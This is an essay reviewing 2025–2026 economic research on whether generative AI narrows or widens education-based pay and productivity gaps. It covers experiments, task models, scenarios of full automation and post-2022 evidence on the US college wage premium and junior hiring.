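*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI makes office work easier for people with less education. In late 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of a degree. The more educated group had completed more than half of a degree, and most had graduated.

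Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliances store. They had to study a short report with a chart and a table, identify the cause and reply with a solution. Good work could earn them gift cards worth up to about $18. Roughly half the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that already had access to the report. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI.

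The table shows the more educated group's lead, measured in standard deviations of the scores of less educated people who worked without AI.

| Lead of the more educated group | No AI during the task | AI during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the task | 0.548 | 0.139 |
| Score on the questions afterwards, without AI | 0.300 | 0.200 |

AI improved the work of less educated people by 1.242 standard deviations and that of more educated people by 0.834, closing three-quarters of the gap between them. The remaining gap of 0.139 could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI did far better than more educated people without it.

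Most of this equalizing effect disappeared once nobody had AI. The education gap was 0.200 among people who had used AI and 0.300 among those who had not, but these gaps are not reliably different. Having used AI did no harm on average, and less educated people who had used it did slightly better on the questions than those who had not.

The scores seem reliable. A language model graded the answers, but two students who graded a tenth of them by hand, without knowing who had used AI, gave similar grades. About 13 per cent of the people who were not supposed to use AI probably did anyway, which would make the measured effect of AI too small.

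The implications for pay are less clear. Of the people who used the assistant, 64 per cent pasted its full text into their reply. Among those who asked it for help with most of the task, those who spent little time on the reply scored as well as those who spent longer. Their own effort seems to have added little to the reply, though it did help them answer the questions afterwards. If a person adds nothing to the AI's answer, an employer has no reason to pay either a graduate or a high school leaver for it. So AI that appears to make work easier in an experiment could replace workers in a real office, especially if the model is much better than GPT-4.1.

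The task also came with all the information needed to solve it, which real problems often lack. A study that Cruces and colleagues cite found that business advice from AI helped Kenyan entrepreneurs who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly. People can paste in a good answer to a self-contained question, but to run a business they must decide which advice suits it. AI may therefore narrow the gap on well-defined tasks and widen it where people have to choose what to do. That would fit Epoch AI's finding that models do worst at deciding what matters.

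### Easy tasks and expert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on a job depends on which of its tasks machines take. They compare two kinds of American clerk whose work computers partly took over after 1980.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
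| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over accounting clerks' easier work, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that need specialist knowledge. For inventory clerks, it took over the hardest work, such as pricing and tracking stock, and left counting and shelving. Far more people could then work as inventory clerks, so employment in that job grew and inflation-adjusted pay fell.

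It is less obvious why removing easy tasks should reduce the number of jobs, since anyone who could do the whole job before can presumably still do the hard part. Autor and Thompson argue that clerks now spend more of their time on expert tasks, which raises the barrier to entry. An accounts office today has little use for someone who files well but struggles to reconcile a bank statement. But employment may also have fallen because each clerk could handle more accounts and firms did not need many more accounts kept. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible, but they rule it out in their model by assuming that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that their total spending rises.

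The two occupations fit a broader pattern across 303 American occupations. Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in each task by counting the rare, specialized words in its official description. Where automation and new tasks raised an occupation's expertise by one standard deviation between 1980 and 2018, pay rose by about 18 per cent relative to other occupations, and employment tended to fall. These occupational averages don't show what happened to individual workers. When less skilled people enter an occupation, its average pay falls even if nobody already in it takes a pay cut.

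AI can affect educated workers in the same field differently, because a task that is easy for one may be expert work for another. Autor and Thompson (2026) use software engineering as an example in *Beyond Job Displacement*. AI that writes basic code frees senior engineers for design, so their pay should rise. Junior engineers' pay should fall because writing basic code is their expert task, though more people may enter the field. In medicine, AI diagnosis could lower doctors' pay and raise that of nurse practitioners, if the law allows them to diagnose. Nurse practitioners are also highly educated, so this would reward a shorter course of study without making education worthless.

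Anthropic's data suggest that AI is more likely to affect graduates the way computers affected inventory clerks, because the tasks it leaves them would, on average, need less schooling. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, such occupations would employ more people but pay less. This holds only if people keep doing the remaining tasks. If AI takes over those too, pay and employment can both fall.

### Making tasks simpler

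Even when people keep a task, AI can lower the skill it requires. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification and include it in a model of the American labour market. In the model, a worker's output on a task is

y = ℓ × γ × f(h, r)

where ℓ is the time spent on the task, γ is how productive people are at it, and f depends on how well the worker's skills h match the task's requirements r. AI can raise γ (augmentation), give the task to a machine (automation) or lower r (simplification).

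Suppose a task requires a skill level of 8, and output is proportional to the share of that requirement a worker meets. Workers with skill levels of 8 and 4 produce 1 and 0.5. If γ doubles, they produce 2 and 1, so the more skilled worker still produces twice as much. If the requirement falls to 5 instead, they produce 1 and 0.8, so the more skilled worker produces only 25% more.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated how skills affect pay from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, and used language models to rate what AI could do to each task. In their scenario of moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 per cent. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24 per cent. A ratio of 5 to 1, for example, would fall to 3.8 to 1. Simplification causes nearly all of this narrowing, while automation and augmentation cause most of the rise in average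 pay.

AI lowers the pay for every kind of skill, but it lowers the pay for verbal skill most, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of their value. Degrees in engineering and architecture therefore gain value relative to degrees in law and philosophy. People also become less skilled, because they learn by doing tasks that challenge them and AI has made those tasks easier.

These results assume that everyone uses AI, although less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. The predicted rise in wages depends on this assumption much more than the predicted fall in inequality does. When Althoff and Reichardt allow for the cost of adoption, the gain in average wages shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but pay inequality still falls by 15 per cent.

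### Easier entry to occupations

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, start from similar ideas but reach a less equal result. In their main model, each occupation requires a minimum level of expertise. AI raises pay in an occupation by making the people in it more productive, but it also reduces pay by lowering the minimum, which lets in competitors.

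When the minimum expertise for an occupation falls, the number of new competitors depends on how many people were just below the old minimum. Suppose that, of 1,000 workers, 150 have expertise between 6 and 7 out of 10, but only 5 have expertise between 9 and 10. Lowering an occupation's minimum from 7 to 6 would then add 150 new competitors, while lowering it from 10 to 9 would add only 5. Surgeons, whose work requires rare expertise, could therefore become more productive without much new competition.

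Hosseini and Lichtinger used language models to rate 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without AI. In the resulting simulation, pay rises sharply in the occupations that need the most expertise. Workers in upper-middle occupations also become more productive, but less scarce. Pay in the worst-paid occupations rises a little because some workers leave for better jobs. Overall, the pay gap between occupations grows.

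Althoff and Reichardt's model predicts that AI will reduce inequality, while Hosseini and Lichtinger's predicts that AI will increase it. The first compares all workers and the second compares occupations, but the more important difference is probably how each model treats two people doing the same task. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI helps the weaker person more, as it did in Argentina. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's main model, people either qualify for an occupation or do not, and the largest productivity gains go to the occupations that need the most expertise.

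In an extended version, Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate how long it takes to retrain from each occupation to every other, and assume that AI shortens this time. They estimate that easier retraining by itself reduces pay gaps between occupations by about 9 per cent, with four-fifths of that reduction coming within nine years. Gains in productivity could outweigh this effect.

Both papers use language models to rate how much language models help, and Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that such ratings are difficult to check. Both papers also hold the set of tasks fixed, which leaves out any new work that AI creates. If the papers are right about the top of the scale, a degree that only gets someone into the upper middle would lose some of its value, while the most advanced training would become more valuable. That would hurt ordinary students, because few can reach the top occupations even when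 AI lowers the requirements.

### New work

History gives some reason to expect new work for educated people. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), Autor, Chin and colleagues define new work as job titles that appear for the first time in the US census's list of occupations. By this definition, 18 per cent of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, according to a 2026 summary of the same title from the Stone Center, the authors' research centre at MIT.

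Young and educated people are more likely to get new kinds of jobs. People with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. New jobs pay about 1.8 per cent more than comparable older work, according to the NBER summary, and the premium is about four times as large for jobs linked to a new technology as for other new jobs. The premium for technology-linked jobs also fades faster. Technology-linked titles introduced since 2000 pay about 9 per cent more, those from 1980–2000 about 3.5 per cent more, and those from the 1970s hardly any more.

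The economists think new work pays a premium because few people have the necessary expertise at first. Census records from 1940 and 1950 support this. People who did new work in 1940 earned more in 1950 than others who had started on the same pay, even if they were no longer doing new work. They seem to have learned something of lasting value.

A premium of 1.8 per cent is tiny compared with the gap between college and high school pay, so new work can directly explain only a little of what a degree earns. But comparing people within the same occupation misses part of new work's importance. If a new technology creates an occupation made up of graduates, such as data science, the comparison leaves out the difference in pay between data scientists and clerks.

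Autor and Thompson think new expertise will keep appearing, and call the opposite belief the "lump of expertise fallacy". But they warn that new expertise usually benefits people other than those whose expertise has lost its value. Few displaced factory workers became programmers, and radiologists whom AI surpasses probably won't become AI researchers.

The case for more schooling assumes that people will learn new work before AI does. But Korinek and Suh (2024) argue in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. For example, writing instructions for an AI system was a new job in 2023, but it consisted of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. If AI can already do each of these steps, it may be able to do the new job as soon as the job exists.

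The period when people and computers work better together can be short. In chess, Autor and Thompson note, a person and a computer together played better for a while than either could alone, but soon the computer played better without the person.

### When AI can do all the work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over harder and harder tasks. In their model, if there is a limit to how difficult the tasks people can do are, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If there is always a harder task that people can do, wages can rise forever, provided machines do not advance too quickly.

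Wages can also collapse before machines do everything. With the values Korinek and Suh use, output is

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital (machines and computers), L is labour and A is a productivity constant of 0.5. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labour. The formula applies as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ). If K/L is lower, there is too little capital to do all the tasks machines could do, and more labour than the remaining tasks need, so people do some of the machines' tasks too. They then compete directly with machines, and the wage falls to A. The table gives the wage for one unit of labour and either 4.6 units of capital, where Korinek and Suh start their simulations, or twice as much.

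| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 4.6 units of capital | Wage with 9.2 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 | 1.63 |
| 60% | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it lowers them once too many people compete for too few tasks. More capital delays the fall, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

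In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow steadily if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before that point. If machines can do every task within five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but cannot yet do some very hard ones. Wages then collapse and begin to recover around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

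Most of these simulations treat all workers as alike, so they leave out any return to schooling. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers can earn more and more while most people's labour loses value. Education would then pay only for people who could join the superstars.

Pascual Restrepo, one of the economists behind the theory that graduates earn more because they learn new technologies sooner, examines what pay would be worth after AGI arrives. In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, AI can do any economically valuable task with enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. A person whose work AI also does then earns

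wage = p × c

where p is the value of a unit of computing and c is the number of units a machine needs to replicate the person's work. If a worker's skills allow several tasks, the one that takes most computing counts. People whose work nobody bothers to automate earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate it.

Restrepo takes skills as given, but the formula implies that schooling would raise a person's hourly pay by p × (c₁ − c₀), where p is the value of a unit of computing, and c₀ and c₁ are the units needed to replicate an hour of the person's work before and after school. Suppose a unit is worth $1, and a machine needs 30 units to replicate an hour of a care worker's job but only 10 for an hour of an accountant's. A care worker who studied accountancy for three years would gain nothing, however hard the course was, because accounting would pay $10 an hour and care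 work $30. A course that raised the computing needed to replicate their care work from 30 units to 35 would add $5 an hour to their pay. A subject's difficulty for students would matter only if the subject was also difficult for machines, and Moravec's observation about draughts and one-year-olds suggests that people and machines often find different things difficult.

In this economy, output grows with computing power while wages approach a fixed level, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Yet Restrepo concludes that total wages would be higher than before AGI. He argues that people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much in total. Because this minimum applies only to total wages, workers whose skills were scarce can still lose heavily when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they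 could do. Many of those workers would presumably be highly educated.

Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but rise in Restrepo's, and the two results are compatible because they use different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start out with plenty of machines that make their labour more valuable, and after full automation they earn 0.5, the same amount they would produce with no machines. People in Restrepo's separate zone would also need land and equipment to match their present output. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if they have to compete with the AGI economy for these resources, though AGI might also make them more plentiful. Higher wages are therefore not guaranteed for a worker who owns nothing but skills.

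Even someone who expects full automation may have good reason to go to college first. At 2 per cent interest, a degree that costs $120,000, including lost wages, and raises pay by $20,000 a year would repay its cost after about six and a half years of work. If the higher pay lasted for 15 years after graduation, it would be worth about $257,000 at the same rate, more than twice the cost of the degree. But in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, wages would collapse before a student who enrolled at the start had finished a four-year degree.

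## What wages and hiring show since 2022

Since 2022, American college graduates have lost part of their pay advantage, and young people's employment has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. Both changes are what one would expect if AI has begun to do work that requires education. But interest rates, remote work and the pay of low-wage workers also changed quickly in those years.

### The college wage premium after 2022

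The economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín calculate that the college wage premium, measured in logarithms, fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to their abstract on Marginal Revolution. This means that people with at least a bachelor's degree earned about 87 per cent more per hour than people without one in 2022 and 78 per cent more in 2026, which is roughly the mid-1990s level. The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion* (2026) reports from the same paper that graduates' hourly pay fell by about 2 per cent after inflation, the first such drop in data going back to 1979, while other workers' pay rose by about 3.3 per cent.

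Most of the change therefore came from rising pay among people without degrees. If graduates' real pay had stayed at its 2022 level, the premium would still have fallen to about 81 per cent. The premium can narrow in this way without any use of AI, for example when a warehouse has to raise pay to keep its staff.

The three economists infer demand from supply and pay, as earlier versions of the model did. They conclude that demand for graduates fell relative to demand for other workers in every year from 2022 to 2026, the first sustained fall in a series that starts in 1914. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 1.62, as Autor, Goldin and Katz estimated, the lower premium contributes 1.62 × (−0.051), or −0.083, to the change in relative demand. Relative demand then fell only if relative supply grew by less than 0.083 in four years, or about 2 per cent a year. That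 is close to its average growth between 1979 and 2017, so it is hard to tell whether demand shrank or stopped growing. If σ is 2.5, the contribution is −0.128 and a fall is much more likely. In either case, a shortage of low-paid staff would also show up as lower relative demand for graduates.

To estimate AI's share, the economists compared wage growth across occupations. By 2026, going from no AI exposure to full exposure lowered wages by 0.086 in logarithms, relative to 2022. The average graduate's occupation had an exposure of 0.473 and the average non-graduate's 0.302, so AI would have lowered the premium by

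0.086 × (0.473 − 0.302) = 0.015

The abstract puts this at roughly 28 per cent of the total fall of 0.051 and calls the patterns "noncausal". The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole difference in wage growth between more and less exposed occupations. The share is too high if something else held back pay in office jobs, and too low if people who left exposed occupations pushed down pay elsewhere. The blogger who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution does not think AI is driving the changes.

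Some economists expected the premium to fall for other reasons. Researchers at the Cleveland Fed (2025) found that technology had favoured neither graduates nor other workers since about 2000, and projected that the premium would fall over the coming decades if graduates' share of employment kept growing. In Hassan and colleagues' model, the premium starts to fall in the 2010s because fewer new technologies are arriving. These explanations fit a slow decline better than a drop of nine percentage points in four years, so they probably account for only part of that drop. Higher pay for people without degrees is a more convincing alternative to AI as an explanation, because it shows up directly in the wage figures.

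### Pay in exposed occupations

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) covered only American industries that rely on office work, such as finance, information and professional services. It compared occupations at the 90th percentile of the exposure scale with those at the 10th.

| Measure of pay | Latest year | Change in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones |
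|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay in a government survey of employers | 2025 | −4.9% |
| Pay offered in job adverts | 2026 | −8.7% |
| Estimated starting pay in new positions | 2026 | −10.8% |

Pay for new positions usually responds to the market before the pay of existing staff does, which may explain why the last two figures are larger. The estimates of starting pay are also less reliable, because they are partly predictions of what a job pays. Revelio, a company that collects online CVs and job adverts, produces them by combining adverts with data from salary websites, visa applications and surveys.

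Starting pay fell by about 7.5 per cent in junior positions and 3.2 per cent in mid-level ones, with no clear change in senior positions. Junior staff over 40 were affected too. These falls are all smaller than the overall fall of 10.8 per cent, so part of the overall fall may come from a change in which positions employers filled.

Total employment in exposed occupations did not detectably change, but the yearly rate at which workers moved straight to another job fell by 2.8 percentage points, or 29 per cent. Across the whole sample, a 10 per cent higher wage went with about 23 per cent fewer departures, but this link weakened in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT appeared. Azar and colleagues conclude that these workers have fewer alternatives, so their employers can pay them less without losing them.

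The comparison is relative, so rising pay for cleaners or security guards would also look like a loss for analysts. But the results held when the economists compared more and less exposed jobs within the same broad occupation, and when they adjusted for remote work and for shocks to particular industries and firms.

### Returns to schooling and experience

The premium can fall because the occupations graduates enter pay less, or because extra schooling adds less to pay within each occupation. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) found evidence of the second. It used data from 2018 to June 2026 from the same American household survey as the premium study to compare people with more and less schooling in the same occupation. It compared the most exposed quarter of jobs, which includes software developers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes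 truck drivers and waiters.

Before ChatGPT's release, an extra year of schooling raised pay by 7.5 log points in exposed occupations and 1.7 in the comparison group. (For small changes, a log point is about 1 per cent.) Afterwards, the return fell to 6.9 in exposed occupations and stayed at 1.7 in the comparison group. Using unrounded figures and before other adjustments, the return changed by 0.55 log points less favourably in exposed occupations than in the comparison group. In an exposed occupation, four more years of schooling used to raise pay by about 35 per cent and now raise it by about 32 per cent.

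The return to experience changed in a less uniform way. At three years of experience, an additional year became worth 0.26 log points more than before, and at twenty-five years it became worth 0.12 less. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI supplies codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down and teach. In their model, the return to schooling is proportional to

E / (E + M)

where E is the codified knowledge a worker brings to the job and M is the amount AI supplies. As M grows, the worker's own knowledge becomes a smaller part of the total, so another year of school adds less to pay, even if the worker becomes more productive. Judgement learned through practice becomes more valuable because it is still scarce, and people gain it fastest early in their careers. Long-serving workers also lose some of the value of routines that AI has made obsolete.

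The estimated fall in the return to schooling depends on how researchers treat high earners. To protect privacy, the survey does not record the exact pay of people at the top, who make up 11.5 per cent of the exposed group but only 0.7 per cent of the comparison group. Until early 2023 it recorded their pay as a fixed cap of about $2,885 a week, then began switching to the average pay of the top 3 per cent. If the economists treat these averages as each person's real pay, their estimate shrinks from −0.55 to −0.09. They have good reason not to, because the averages remove the link between schooling and pay among top earners. When they instead treat everyone above the old cap, in every year, as earning at least that much, they get −0.53. They also mention a 2026 working paper in which Absawy uses the same survey but finds a rising education premium. The switch to averages raises recorded pay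 in jobs held mostly by graduates, so it may explain the disagreement but cannot explain why the overall premium fell.

The evidence on experience is weaker. The early-career gain nearly disappears with a different measure of exposure, and the late-career loss may have begun before ChatGPT. If employers have become choosier about beginners, the young people they still hire may be unusually capable, which would make early experience look more valuable than it is.

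### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records suggest that employers are hiring fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. In the August 2026 revision, which includes data to June, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI was about 11 per cent lower than in November 2022. In the other three-fifths it was about 10 per cent higher. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 89/110). The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

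There is no similar gap among experienced workers, and no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by 6 per cent across the sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or be dismissed, so the gap comes from reduced hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to the AI, but not where they mostly work on tasks with it. This supports the view that AI caused the decline, since there is no obvious reason higher interest rates would affect the two groups of occupations differently.

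They explain the age difference much as Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain wages. To test this, they scored occupations on codified knowledge, using required education and formally taught subjects, and on tacit knowledge, using required experience and activities such as coaching. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that relied more on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that relied more on tacit knowledge. But the pattern for codified knowledge loses statistical significance when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may only reflect a few bad years for young people in graduate occupations.

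The same problem affects the main result. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other occupational characteristics.

| Adjusted for | Gap, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | 4.1 |
| Share of remote or hybrid job adverts | −15 | 4.6 |
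| Share of graduates | −9 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it barely distinguishable from chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this may remove part of AI's effect, because graduate occupations would suffer if AI replaces knowledge that people learn at college. But if the pandemic damaged the education of people now in their early twenties, the smaller figure is more accurate. The data cannot show how much to adjust because hardly any graduate occupations have low exposure to AI.

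The sample of ADP's customers also has a larger share of large firms, and of people in exposed occupations, than the American economy as a whole. The next table shows how the same gap changed from 2022 to 2024 in the ADP data and in the American Community Survey, a national household survey.

| Gap among the youngest workers, percentage points | Payroll sample | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13 | −2 |
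| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The two sources agree closely on private office work but not on hospitals, schools and government. Changes to the survey's population weights in 2024 may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, the 19 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates.

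Their findings on pay also conflict with those of Azar and colleagues. In the payroll records, starting pay for young people shows no obvious relationship with exposure. Base pay has grown a little more slowly in exposed occupations for people of all ages who stayed in their jobs. The payroll figures record actual pay rather than estimates from CVs and adverts, but they leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in exposed, well-paid jobs. Azar and colleagues also studied only office industries. The government survey's 4.9 per cent fall in relative pay is probably the most reliable wage figure, because it does not depend on either company's data.

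### What has happened to new graduates

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined whether unemployment had risen among recent graduates, as one might expect if employers were hiring far fewer beginners. They used the American household survey for June, July and August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education and whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

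Unemployment among young graduates did not rise significantly, either on its own or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

These results are compatible with a large fall in hiring for exposed jobs, because people who cannot get the job they trained for often take another. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 graduates looking for work, 600 find exposed jobs, 350 find other jobs and 50 are unemployed. If employers cut exposed jobs for graduates by 10 per cent, 60 people have to look elsewhere. If 50 of them find work in shops or warehouses, unemployment in the group rises only from 5 to 6 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation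 in a household survey.

If AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, those summers are a poor baseline for 2026. Young people without degrees are not an ideal comparison group either, because their unemployment has risen too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats that rise as evidence that AI is not the main problem, on the grounds that AI should hurt graduates more. It also reports that 85 per cent of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly. But an occupation can grow while its employers hire fewer beginners, as the payroll data suggest.

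Research that follows graduates by field of study gives a better idea of what they do instead. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, measured the exposure of each college major by the jobs its graduates used to enter:

exposure of a major = Σ (share of its graduates in an occupation × exposure of that occupation)

If 60 per cent of a major's graduates went into jobs with an exposure of 0.6 and the rest into jobs with an exposure of 0.3, the major's score is 0.48. The shares predate the spread of large language models, so later changes in where graduates work cannot affect the score. The Census Bureau's version, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that among graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

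These results help reconcile the payroll study with Fairlie and Wu's. Some graduates who would once have entered exposed occupations have no job at first, but many others take lower-paid work, which the unemployment rate does not capture. This loss of pay matters for the value of a degree, though the results are early and the graduates may catch up. Phil Hill, an education technology analyst, thinks the research strengthens the case that AI is responsible but leaves the slump in technology hiring as another possible cause. Hill (2026) implies in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that the two causes are hard to separate by major, since programming is among the most exposed occupations and computing graduates depend heavily on technology firms.

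### Comparing people and firms that use AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't seems more direct than relying on exposure. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found in American CVs and job adverts that junior employment fell in firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not. The fall came from reduced hiring for junior jobs, as in the payroll records. But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A software company that hired too many juniors in 2021 might both buy AI tools and stop recruiting, even if the tools replaced no one.

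In Denmark, by contrast, AI chatbots spread widely and changed people's tasks but had no measurable effect on average earnings or hours. This finding comes from 2025 research by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, summarized by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, which combined surveys of chatbot use with official records. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 1 per cent.

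This is strong evidence about people in work during the first years of chatbots. It is weak evidence about people who were never hired, since they would not appear among either users or non-users at work. If AI lowered pay across a whole occupation, users and non-users would both lose, and comparing them would not reveal the drop. The study also predates the AI agents of 2026, and averages can hide gains for some workers that cancel losses for others. Still, the Danish results are a reason not to assume that wide use of AI soon leads to lower pay.

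### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates reduce hiring, and people looking for a first job suffer most when firms stop recruiting but keep their existing staff. However, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so adjusting for sensitivity leaves the gap in the payroll data unchanged. The measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some effects on office jobs. The gap also kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

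Technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic and then laid many people off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without computer occupations and without technology firms, and the gap hardly changed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues still found that the return to schooling fell by 0.49 log points when they left out computing and mathematical jobs. The technology slump may have hurt computing graduates badly, but it cannot explain the losses in customer service and other office work.

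The timing is a more serious problem for the claim that AI is responsible. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. Graduates from 2021 onwards were also less likely than earlier ones to enter exposed jobs. Employ America, a policy research group, notes that the gap between the employment rates of recent graduates and all workers peaked at 12.1 percentage points in graduates' favour in summer 2021, and had narrowed by 0.6 points when ChatGPT appeared. It narrowed by another point over the following year. That was faster, but it was still early for AI to have changed much recruitment.

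In the payroll data, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and shops but not offices. It has since fallen by about 30 points. This decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have started it, though it could have prolonged it. Roughly 13 points of the decline had occurred by that month and only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 points came later, so that reversal cannot explain them.

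Remote work is the strongest alternative explanation for those 17 points. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT, and he blames remote work rather than AI. New employees who work from home are harder to train and supervise. The New York Fed found that firms were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and graduates' unemployment in 2026. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job adverts, and concluded that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI exposure on junior hiring.

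When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires. They also found that young people lost ground in exposed jobs that are not suited to working from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk. Remote work cannot easily explain that, and neither can a surplus of graduates, because many of these jobs do not require a degree. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, and there it extends to people in their late twenties.

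This, together with the difference between handing tasks over to AI and sharing them with it, makes it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations, though by less than the full 19 per cent. In *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (2026), Tucker Smith of the Dallas Fed similarly concludes that employers want fewer people for positions in which AI does the tasks more efficiently. The case that AI lowered the college premium is weaker, because rising pay for people without degrees explains more of the fall than any change among graduates. Some of the exposed jobs in which young people are losing ground, such as receptionist, never required a degree, and replacing those workers with AI pushes the premium up.

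## Whether people still build skill when AI does the practice

Years of schooling are a good measure of skill only if a year in class produces roughly a year's worth of learning. Pupils could always copy from friends, but that took effort and the friends made mistakes. A chatbot will do almost any school exercise in seconds, so a pupil can now complete a course without doing most of the practice.

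Homework marks measure performance, meaning what a person can do with whatever help is at hand. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a retitled and more cautious version of the paper on the recovery mechanism, separates this from learning:

learning = K₁ − K₀

K₀ and K₁ are what the person can do alone before and after the practice. A pupil might solve 5 out of 10 problems alone, then all 10 with a chatbot, then only 5 alone a week later. The pupil performed much better with the chatbot but learned nothing. Fan points out that practice which feels hard because people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes often produces longer-lasting knowledge. A tool that removes this difficulty may therefore remove some of the learning.

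Unaided ability still matters even if AI is always available, although few people need to do long division by hand. Someone has to notice when the AI is wrong, and pupils who never master fractions will struggle with algebra. People who only pass on an AI's answer, as many did in the Argentine experiment, may also find nobody willing to pay them for it.

### Three experiments in which people did worse alone

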